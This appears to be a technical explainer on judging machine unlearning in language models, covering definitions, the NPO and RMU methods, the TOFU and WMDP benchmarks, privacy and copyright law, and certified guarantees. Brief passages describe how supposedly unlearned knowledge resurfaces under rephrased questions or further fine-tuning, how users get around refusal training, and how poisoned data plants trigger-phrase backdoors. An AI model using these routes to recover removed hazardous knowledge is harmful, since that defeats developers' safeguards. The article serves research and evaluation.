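# Judging Whether a Language Model Has Unlearned: Missing Guarantees and the Reliance on Benchmarks

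## What machine unlearning is and how its success is judged

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing the effect of chosen data, or chosen knowledge, from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it has grown with large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots. LLMs learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from enormous collections of text, much of it scraped from the web. The text includes home addresses, copyrighted novels and technical papers on dangerous viruses, and a trained model can reproduce some of it. A developer who wants to remove some of this material from a model has to change the model and then show that the change worked. For language models, researchers have neither an agreed formal definition of success nor a practical way to prove it, so most papers report scores on a few sets of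 test questions instead.

### Why deleting the data is not enough

A database stores each record in a known place, so an administrator can delete the row and its backups, and later queries no longer return it. A trained language model has no such rows to delete, because training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at a time in response to every example. Each adjustment also depends on the ones before it. Deleting the original document after training leaves the parameters unchanged.

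*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), the paper that gave the field its name, describes the problem in terms of data lineage, which is everything a system has computed from a piece of data and everything computed from those results. For example, a member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. News about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after the owner deleted the search from the history. The paper also cites a more serious case, in which an attacker who had a model for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

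The obvious remedy is to remove the data from the training set and retrain. This removes the data's influence by construction, but it is slow. Cao and Yang found that removing one bad sample from a detector of malicious JavaScript took more than a day of retraining. A large language model costs far more to train, and deletion requests arrive over time. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) adds that finding the data can also take a lot of work, such as locating every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. It suggests saving up requests and honouring them together, since many developers retrain their models periodically anyway. Unlearning is for cases where periodic retraining is too slow or too expensive.

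### Two authors out of 200

In *TOFU*, for example, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with birthplaces, parents' professions and book titles, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned existing language models (trained them further) on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are fictional, the models could only have learned about them from this training. In the easiest version of the task, a model must forget two of the 200 authors.

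The 40 question-answer pairs about those two authors are the forget set. The other 3,960 are the retain set, on which the model should keep its performance. The unlearned model is compared with a retrained model, which is the same starting model fine-tuned on only the 198 remaining authors. If asked where one of the missing authors was born, the retrained model may decline to answer or guess from the sound of the name, and the unlearned model should do much the same.

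Both sets matter because forgetting alone is easy. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question reveals nothing about the two authors but is useless for everything else.

The example is easier than real cases in two ways. Retraining takes little compute, because the model learned about the authors in a short fine-tuning run and not in its original training on web text. The forget set is also known exactly. When the target is something like knowledge of how to make a weapon, nobody can list all the training documents that contributed to it, so researchers have to use a set of test questions instead. Papers also use "forget set" and "retain set" for such questions.

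### The main families of methods

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to raise this loss on the forget set, in the hope of roughly undoing what training did. The method's weakness is that the loss can rise without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that an example's effect on the parameters can stay just as strong after the model has stopped predicting it, so the parameters keep changing and the model ends up producing gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. A common precaution is to train on the retain set at the same time, or to penalise changes in the model's predictions there, but this is not always enough. Maini and colleagues asked a model about an invented author's plans after two passes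 of one such variant, and its answer ended in "running running running".

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to such an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

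$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating this shows that NPO takes the gradient-ascent step for each example and multiplies it by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier, which makes the first step identical to gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, once an answer has become ten times less likely, the multiplier is down to about 0.18, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Examples that the model no longer predicts therefore stop pushing the parameters around. In their theoretical analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

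Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the probabilities that come out of the model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, acts on its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The method picks a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ at the outset and keeps it fixed. It then minimises

$$\lVert M(x_f)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert M(x_r)-M_0(x_r)\rVert^2,$$

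averaged over tokens, where $M$ is the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training and $M_0$ the activation at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. The first term drives the activations on hazardous text $x_f$ towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble processing. The second holds the activations on harmless text $x_r$ where they were, and the constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the vector and the balance between the two terms. In one seven-billion-parameter model, RMU cut accuracy on multiple-choice biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and cost only one percentage point on a general knowledge test. The damage was concentrated close to the target: scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, including on introductory material that the researchers would have liked to keep.

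Another approach is to train the model to refuse. Maini and colleagues paired the forget-set questions with a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and fine-tuned the model on those pairs together with the retain set. They also questioned whether anyone can tell if a model that abstains still contains the information.

Finally, a developer can leave the parameters alone and adjust what goes into the model or what comes out of it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) classes such methods as inference-time unlearning. The simplest is a filter that blocks questions or answers mentioning the two authors. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which a developer trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and little else, then subtracts its scores for each possible next token from those of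 the main model. A developer can also just instruct a capable model to pretend that it has never heard of Harry Potter. Liu notes that this works best for famous subjects. To hide an obscure person's address this way, the developer would have to write the address into the instructions, from which it might leak.

A filter around an unchanged model is a clear case of suppression because it stops certain content from appearing but leaves whatever produced it in place. Removal means eliminating the training data's influence on the model itself. Methods that alter parameters may aim at removal, but altering parameters does not guarantee it, since refusal training also alters them and can leave that influence in place.

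### From search links to language models

Privacy was the first motive for machine unlearning. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and Cao and Yang report that Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling by October of that year. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now contains this right, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Such requests are manageable for a search index, but, as Liu observes, the policymakers did not have machine learning in mind.

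Cao and Yang also considered other uses. For example, an attacker might slip misleading samples into the training data of a malware detector, and its operator would then want the detector to forget them quickly. With language models, the material to be forgotten grew to include copyrighted books and news articles, and hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues argue for removing hazardous knowledge because developers mostly rely on training models to refuse harmful requests, and users find ways around the refusals. If the knowledge were gone, getting around the refusals would gain users nothing. This argument holds only if unlearning removes the knowledge, or at least suppresses it in a way that is very hard to undo.

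Liu sorts these motives into access revocation, where someone withdraws data that the developer had no right to keep, and model correction, where the developer wants to repair a fault. The distinction affects how much evidence is enough. A person with a legal claim may need proof that the data's influence is gone, while a developer who wants to lower a risk may reasonably accept a model that looks safe enough in tests.

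The early techniques could be proved to work. Cao and Yang rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on the data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for example, needs only counts of how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Subtracting one message's words from the counts and recomputing the filter gives the same result as training without that message. For the JavaScript detector, forgetting took less than a second. The parameters of a neural network do not break down into sums of this kind.

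In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way round this called SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their answers. Suppose the 200 authors were spread over ten shards of 20. If the two to be forgotten fell in the same shard, only that shard's model would need retraining, on 18 authors, with about a tenth of the computation of full retraining. As Lizzo and Heck explain, though, a developer must set this up before training begins and store many models. It doesn't help with a language model that already exists. Large models also benefit from training on all the data together, which splitting it prevents.

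Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, extended unlearning to existing language models by applying gradient ascent to passages that models of up to 2.7 billion parameters had memorised. They reported that the passages became hard to extract, with little loss of general ability. Most later work also trains a finished model for a few more rounds. This approach is fast and needs no preparation, but it provides no proof that the model has unlearned the data.

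### Proof and measurement

SISA and the method of Jang and colleagues call for different evidence. SISA is a form of exact unlearning, which means the model it produces has the same distribution as the retrained model. The comparison is between distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data rarely give identical models. The procedure is the evidence, or in Liu's words, "The algorithm is the proof." No remaining part of the system was trained on the forgotten data, so nobody has to examine the finished model.

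Procedures that take less computation and aim only to come close to the retrained model are called approximate unlearning. Some are certified, meaning they have a mathematical bound on how far the result can be from the retrained model, but the known bounds mostly apply to much simpler models. The rest have to be judged by measuring the result. Jang and colleagues, for example, gave a model openings of various lengths from a target passage and measured how much of the true continuation it reproduced. They also measured how often its top guess for the next token was correct. They called the passage forgotten if both figures fell to the average for text the model had never seen. This is a sensible test of whether the model will recite the passage, but it was not designed to detect whether the model can still state the same facts in other words.

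Comparison with a retrained model would be more informative, but it is unavailable for most language models. Outsiders usually cannot obtain the training data, and retraining would cost too much even if they could. Researchers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions. A low score on questions about the material to forget counts as success, as does a high score on questions about other material. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of these benchmarks, concede that without provable guarantees, benchmarks "would seem to be the best measure of progress in this area".

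They then argue that existing benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and actively misleading at worst. Small, harmless changes to the questions in popular benchmarks brought back information that a model had supposedly unlearned, or exposed much more damage to the knowledge it was meant to keep than the original scores had shown. The field has not settled the matter since. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, describes current methods as largely heuristic and finds no standardised evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppression from genuine forgetting.

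## Deciding what a claim of unlearning promises

Unlearning is hard to judge partly because papers on it promise different things. Researchers first used the word for deletion requests, then extended it to making a model forget an artistic style, a hidden trigger planted by an attacker or a dangerous skill. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that these newer requests need not identify any part of the training data.

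Recent papers define the goal of unlearning differently. *KUDA* (2026) requires the unlearned model to behave like a retrained one, but it uses "forgetting knowledge" and "forgetting set" for the same subset of the training data, even though the same knowledge may also come from other data. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) also takes the retrained model as its reference. It defines the two models as approximately equal ("≈") but does not specify how to measure how close they are. *CALIBURN* (2026) defines the goal without a retrained model, as reducing a model's knowledge of a dataset while preserving its general knowledge. If all three report success, a reader cannot assume that they succeeded at the same task.

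### The retraining-based definition

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the most common formal definition in a general form. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R$ the rest. Write $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ for the distribution of models that training on $R$ can produce, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ for the distribution of models that result when a developer trains on all of $D$ and then applies the unlearning procedure. The procedure achieves approximate unlearning if, for every $D$ and every $F$ within it,

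$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau.$$

Here $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\tau$ is the largest distance the claim allows. If the distributions are identical, the procedure is exact. The distance can compare the models' parameters, or their behaviour for a fixed set of prompts and a fixed method of generating text. The best-known version takes its distance from differential privacy, a theory of how to limit the effect of any single record on a result, and expresses closeness with two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

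Suppose the question is where one of the two forgotten TOFU authors was born. Retrained models name the right city 5% of the time by luck, name a wrong one 55% of the time and decline to answer 40% of the time. One unlearning method produces models with rates of 10%, 55% and 35%. Another produces models that always decline. The total variation distance from the retrained models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the rates, is 5 percentage points for the first method and 60 for the second. The second method reveals less about the author but is further from the retrained models, so under this definition a lower rate of correct answers is not always better.

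To apply the definition, someone needs a list of what is in $F$, a training procedure they could rerun without $F$, and a choice of distance. Many requests to language-model developers lack at least one of these.

### Three requests that do not fit

Yoon and colleagues ask whether a request to "forget Stephen King" covers the facts of King's life, the novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. The request doesn't specify which reading is right, and each one gives a different forget set and therefore a different retrained model to compare with. For example, a developer who deletes only the novels needs a different comparison model from one who also deletes every review of a King film.

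"Forget that Paris is the capital of France" is also a problem for the distance, because the definition leaves the choice of prompts to whoever applies it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether the model should also avoid statements that depend on the fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the comparison covers only the direct question, a model can match the reference there and still reveal the fact when someone asks about the tower. If it covers everything that depends on the fact, it includes a good deal of French history and geography.

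"Forget bioweapons knowledge" is harder still. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that dangerous knowledge can come from combining harmless sources. For example, high school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but deleting all of it would remove far more than anyone intended.

Researchers often lack access to the training procedure too, because they usually start from a finished model that another organisation trained. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) notes that these researchers do not know which examples produced a behaviour, and that their forget set may contain documents the model never saw. For those documents, the definition read literally would require no change, since retraining without them gives the same distribution of models.

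Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem. Yoon and colleagues argue that these requests describe what a model should or should not do, which is a matter of policy. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a system should block only step-by-step weapon instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and they can't settle that by inspecting the training data.

### Why a correctly unlearned model may still answer

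Even a complete list does not guarantee that a retrained model will fail on the forget set. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For 151,598 passages of 50 tokens, their 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced the second half exactly when given the first. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model.

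When researchers deleted only exact copies of the passages from the training data, models trained on the remaining data could still complete up to about 40% of the passages word for word. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, that fell to about 1%. They looked up a random selection of the passages the models could still complete and found near-duplicates in the data for all of them. Under the strictest filter, more of these passages were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

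Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts that the models were unlikely to have seen and created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, for example by replacing tokens at regular intervals with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the original texts after fine-tuning on versions of it that had every second token randomized. A developer who draws up a forget set by searching for matching text could miss all of these versions.

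Facts survive deletion more easily than exact wording, because many documents state the same fact. If the retained data contains an answer, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with an existing measure of memorisation. For a training example $x$ with the correct answer $y$, it is

$$\Pr[\text{model trained on } D \text{ answers } y]-\Pr[\text{model trained on } D \text{ without } x \text{ answers } y].$$

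A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high because a model can learn to repeat the wrong label, but no model would predict it without having seen that example. A typical cat photograph with the right label scores close to zero because a model can learn the same thing from the other cats in the data. Deleting one typical photograph should therefore change almost nothing. Under the retraining-based definition, a developer has to remove only the extra knowledge that the model gained from the forget set.

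### Untraining and unlearning

For someone who wants a dangerous skill gone, this is a disappointing result. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have been using one word for two problems. Untraining, in their terms, reverses the effect of the listed examples and stops there. They would keep "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour or concept that those examples represent. Let $S$ be the listed examples, and let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in the training data that show the behaviour. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the training algorithm and $\mathcal{U}$ for the procedure applied afterwards, the two goals are

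$$\text{untraining:}\quad \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\approx\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S),$$

$$\text{unlearning:}\quad \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\approx\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that the two distributions are indistinguishable under some distance, which Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately leave open. The procedure receives the same examples in both cases. To unlearn, it has to generalise from them to examples that nobody has pointed out.

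They illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of one star and two circles. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because the data contains plenty of others, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it fails on all circles and all stars. The two goals are the same if the forget set contains every example of the behaviour.

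The distinction between untraining and unlearning affects which tests make sense. A membership inference test, which guesses whether a given example was in the training data, suits untraining. But a model could pass it for every listed example of a dangerous skill and still have the skill from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues also describe a finding that models unlearned with NPO, the method that treats every forget-set answer as rejected, stopped producing the target sentence but still produced paraphrases of it. This is a clear failure for an unlearning method, though it may be acceptable for an untraining method. They also cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

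Triantafillou and colleagues admit that it may be impossible in practice to specify $S^{\text{full}}$. They also exclude general abilities, such as a vision model's ability to detect edges, because these come from so many examples that no natural subset accounts for them. Their definition is closer than the older one to what safety researchers want. But in most cases that call for it, such as hazardous biology, nobody can build the reference model, so the definition clarifies the goal but provides no way to check whether it has been met.

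### Derived capabilities

Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model on a precisely listed forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. For other goals, they suggest names such as suppression, editing or alignment. The two papers agree that the tasks need different tests, but a reader who sees "unlearning" on its own in a 2026 paper may have to check which convention the paper follows.

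Their strongest argument concerns derived capabilities, meaning skills that a model gains from the forget set and can apply well beyond it. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and the new model improves at mathematics in general. The company demands that the developer unlearn the solutions. If the model only refuses the problems in that dataset, it will pass any test made from them but still use the skill to solve new problems. A correctly unlearned model should match one retrained without the solutions, so it must lose the improvement unless the retrained model turns out to be equally good because of other data. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend testing with new mathematical problems and comparing the results with a retrained model.

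Data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training set, is a similar case. The attacker wants to change how the model behaves, perhaps only when a secret phrase appears, and does not care whether the model can recite the examples, so a test of recitation would miss the effect. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effect.

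Under this definition, correct unlearning makes the model worse at any useful skill the forget set helped it learn, a consequence they accept. That is reasonable when the developer had no right to the data. It is less attractive when the developer owns the data and only wants to lower a risk, since the developer gains nothing by removing a harmless skill.

Hardly anyone can retrain a large model to get the reference. Yoon and colleagues respond to this objection that a goal can be well defined and still be hard to reach. A developer who cannot retrain could use a stated substitute, such as smaller models trained with and without the forget set, or a copy of the model saved before training on that data began. Without a substitute, the developer could claim only that the model no longer discloses the material.

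### Definitions without a retrained model

Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on the retrained model for comparison. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, object that the retrained model is unknown to outsiders, and that a developer who controls the training could in principle produce outputs that pass the comparison without deleting anything. They propose marginal unlearning, a condition that an auditor can check with only the released model and the original dataset.

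In the test, an auditor flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw an input from the retain set or from a mixture of the retain and forget sets in roughly their original proportions. An observer sees only the model's output and tries to guess which source the input came from. The model satisfies $\varepsilon$-marginal unlearning if no output can shift the odds between the two sources by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ in either direction. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the observer can never be more than about 52.5% sure of either source. A model that gave the same output to every input would pass, so Xu and Strohmer separately require good performance on the retain set.

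"Marginal" refers to what the forget set adds beyond the retained data. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to language models, gives the example of a model trained on two newspaper articles about the same event. The developer has permission to use the *Washington Post* article but not the *New York Times* article. Marginal unlearning removes the phrasing and perspective found only in the *Times* article and leaves the facts that the *Post* also reports. Removing those facts too would discard information that the developer may lawfully use. A model retrained without the *Times* article would also know the shared facts, so the marginal and retraining-based definitions agree in this example.

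Xu and Strohmer prove a more general link. The unlearned and retrained models' outputs have similar distributions if both models predict well on the retain set, the outputs carry little information about the coin, and the retrained model responds similarly to the two sources of input. To conclude that the models match, an auditor must either assume the third condition holds or retrain after all.

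They also offer a more practical version, which limits the average amount of information that the outputs carry about the coin. In the two-author TOFU task, the forget set is 1% of the data, so even on tails only one input in a hundred comes from it. An observer could then guess the coin flip correctly at most 50.5% of the time, even if the model treated the forgotten authors completely differently from the rest. A near-zero average is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless the tolerance shrinks with the forget set.

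Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare how much a model's internal activations reveal, before and after unlearning, about whether a text belongs to the forget set. They count information found only in the original model as unlearned knowledge and information shared by both models as residual knowledge. For example, if the original activations carry 0.8 bits about membership and the new model shares 0.5 of them, 0.3 bits count as unlearned and 0.5 as residual.

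This measure needs no retraining, but even a model retrained without the forget set might not score zero on it. Texts in the forget set may differ from other texts in subject or style, and a model trained on neither could still represent the difference. Without a retrained model for comparison, an auditor cannot easily tell how much of the score comes from training on the forget set.

### Removal, suppression and the law

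The choice of definition also has legal consequences. Bogen and colleagues, who include computer scientists and lawyers, argue that removing information does not achieve suppression, nor does suppressing it achieve removal. Suppressed information may surface later. If a developer removes a person's phone number from the training data and retrains, the model may still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A user can also reintroduce information in a prompt. Given some facts about a person, a model may infer their health from patterns in other people's data, even if it was not trained on that person's records.

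In privacy law, the right remedy depends on the complaint. If someone objects that a company used their data without consent, removal may be enough, regardless of what the model says about them. If they object to exposure, they may need suppression. Bogen and colleagues compare suppression to a 2019 ruling of the European Union's highest court, under which Google had to keep certain links out of its search results in EU countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. Machine-learning researchers often read the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR as covering trained models as well as the data, but lawyers still debate this. Enforcement is also unsettled. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu, Du and colleagues report that a court later overturned the decision.

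Deletion requests again raise the problem of listing what to remove. If someone asks a company to remove all images of them from its training data, the company has to decide whether that includes family photographs or pictures in which they appear in the background. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, which leaves little time to retrain a large model. Suppression has a privacy drawback, because a filter that blocks someone's personal details may have to store them to recognise them.

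In US copyright law, an output can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and courts have no formula for deciding that. Bogen and colleagues conclude that no filter can reliably separate infringing outputs from lawful ones. A filter strict enough to block every infringing picture of Spiderman would probably also block parodies, which the law often permits, and other superheroes in red and blue.

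Removing training data does not solve the problem either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs of the character, and the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey.

A company might also cite a retrained model as evidence in court. If a model trained without an artist's work still produces something similar, the company could argue that the work did not cause the similarity. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or imitations of the work may remain in the data. A different output does not prove the work's influence either, since two training runs on identical data can produce different outputs. Bogen and colleagues advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts,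 and not to treat unlearning as a guarantee of compliance.

### The case for the broad usage

Bogen and colleagues also suggest that the interested parties often care mainly about suppression. This is the best reason for using "unlearning" broadly. A developer worried about bioweapons wants to stop users from getting help with them. Proof that a thousand listed papers no longer influence the model would not reassure the developer much if the model could give the same help from what it had learned in textbooks. Most safety teams would not mind where the model's knowledge came from if nobody could get the help. A behavioural goal also works for a model whose training data is secret.

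Yoon and colleagues accept that such goals are worthwhile and often sufficient, but they object to describing the result as deletion, because readers will expect evidence that nobody has collected. They would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", and provided evidence to match each one. Triantafillou and colleagues doubt that such labels are enough, since "data unlearning" could refer either to what a method is given or to what it achieves.

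The safety argument is convincing about the goal, but it makes the evidence harder to collect. Whether a piece of data still influences a model doesn't depend on who is using it, but whether the model gives dangerous help does, because a determined attacker will look for prompts that the developer did not test. Bogen and colleagues add that a knowledgeable user may need only one harmless-looking detail. A claim about behaviour therefore means little unless it specifies which users' attempts it covers.

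### What a complete claim states

A threat model specifies who might try to recover the unlearned material and what they can do. Thaker and colleagues found that most unlearning papers do not state one. In their own tests, they assumed the weakest reasonable threat model, in which ordinary users ask coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic. They excluded nonsense strings, automated searches for effective prompts and any access to the parameters. At the other extreme, an attacker downloads the model and trains it further. A filter may be adequate against ordinary users, but this attacker can run the model without it.

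Besides the threat model, a complete claim states a target, a reference and a distance. The target is the data or behaviour to be forgotten and the parts of the system the claim covers. Xu, Du and colleagues point out that a chatbot may also keep information in search indexes, caches and stored conversations, so evidence about the model alone does not show that the whole product has forgotten anything. The reference is a retrained model, a stated substitute or, for a claim about behaviour, a fixed standard such as the score from guessing. The distance needs both a formula and a threshold. Xu, Du and colleagues recommend setting thresholds before seeing the results, both for what remains of the target and for damage to everything else, and they treat any untested part of the claim as unsupported.

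A complete version of the claim "our model has forgotten Stephen King" might say that the developer fine-tuned a model on a collection of texts that included 30 listed novels, and then tried to remove the novels' influence from the model's parameters. It would compare the result with ten reference models, fine-tuned from the same starting point, with the same settings, on the same collection without the novels. It would state that the answers of the unlearned and reference models differ by at most 5 percentage points in total variation on 500 questions about the plots and 1,000 unfinished passages, and by no more than that on 1,000 questions about the other texts. The claim would apply to users who can send any English prompt through a chat window but cannot see or change the parameters. It would not cover King's life or the film adaptations. If the starting model's original training included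 the novels, the reference models were also built on that training, and the claim covers only what the fine-tuning added.

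## Asking whether the claim can be proved

Testing the claim about Stephen King's novels would cover only the questions and passages it lists, while a proof would cover every question anyone could ask. Researchers have proved that unlearning works for simple models and, since 2025, for some small neural networks. Both certified and exact unlearning are difficult or expensive for a large language model.

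### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Most certificates use a definition adapted from differential privacy, which Guo, Neel, Sekhari and their colleagues developed in papers from 2020 and 2021. As before, $D$ is the training data, $F$ the forget set, $R$ the rest, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning procedure. He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, give a version that compares the unlearned model directly with a retrained one. For every set $T$ of possible models, it requires

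$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),F)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(R)\in T]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. $T$ could be, for example, all the models that complete a certain person's home address. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much more or less likely such an outcome can become, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare cases that break this limit.

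Suppose that 1% of retrained models would complete the address. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so at most 2.7% of unlearned models, plus $\delta$, can do so. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the limit is 1.1%. A certificate with a large $\varepsilon$ can be valid and still guarantee almost nothing. With $\varepsilon=8$, for example, the factor is about 2,981, and the definition allows nearly all unlearned models to complete the address.

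With a small $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is much stronger than any test result. Because it holds for every set $T$, it covers anything an attacker might do with the finished model, such as sending strange prompts, reading the parameters or training it further. Any such attack would work about as well on a retrained model as on the unlearned one. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also has the old model. He et al. note that comparing the versions from before and after a deletion may be enough to infer the deleted data, even if the developer retrained from scratch.

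Papers differ on what an unlearned model should be compared with. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, explain that comparing it with an ordinarily retrained model generally works only if training involves randomness. Otherwise retraining can produce only one model, and an unlearned model that differs from it slightly would fail. Sekhari and colleagues avoid this problem by also applying the unlearning procedure to the retrained model, with an empty forget set, and comparing the two results.

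This makes the guarantee easier to achieve, but the reference also includes any damage the procedure causes. A procedure that replaced every model's weights with random numbers would satisfy the guarantee with $\varepsilon=0$. Dolgova and Stich (2026) note in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that such a certificate does not guarantee a useful model. A reader has to check accuracy separately.

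### A certificate step by step

The classic certified method works for models such as logistic regression, which could sort email into spam and ordinary mail by giving each word a weight. The method assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning that the loss plotted against the parameters forms a bowl whose curvature never falls below some positive constant. Training finds the bowl's single lowest point, $w^*$. If the developer deletes $m$ of the $n$ training examples, the bowl changes shape slightly and its lowest point moves.

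The developer then estimates where the new lowest point is. At $w^*$ the pulls of all the training examples on the parameters cancel out. Without the deleted examples they no longer do, and one step of Newton's method, a standard way to find the bottom of a curve, corrects for this:

$$w'=w^*+\frac{m}{n-m}\,H^{-1}g.$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient of the loss on the deleted examples, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss on the retained examples.

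For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and its loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$. Training on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 sets $w$ to their mean, 4. To delete the 10, the developer computes its gradient, $4-10=-6$. The curvature is 1 and $m/(n-m)$ is $\tfrac14$, so the step changes $w$ to $4-1.5=2.5$, exactly the mean of the remaining numbers.

The step is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. With other losses, the curvature changes along the way, so the step lands near the new lowest point but not on it. The next task is to prove an upper bound, $\Delta$, on the remaining error. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) proves such a bound for a closely related update. The bound grows with $(m/n)^2$, so deleting ten times as many examples makes it a hundred times larger.

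Finally, the developer adds random noise to every parameter to hide the remaining error. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the standard deviation of the noise is about 4.8 times $\Delta$, the largest possible error. The noise is so much larger than the error that an observer can hardly tell whether the model came from unlearning or retraining. Guo and colleagues instead add the noise to the loss during the original training, so the developer has to plan for deletion before training.

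The first step fails for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its loss has many valleys, ridges and flat stretches, so there is no single lowest point to aim for. The later steps depend on the first. The Newton step can lead uphill where the surface curves the wrong way, and the formula for $\Delta$ divides by the minimum curvature, which is no longer positive. The update also assumes that the pulls balance exactly, but developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches any minimum. Storing the Hessian would also be impractical, since it has $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

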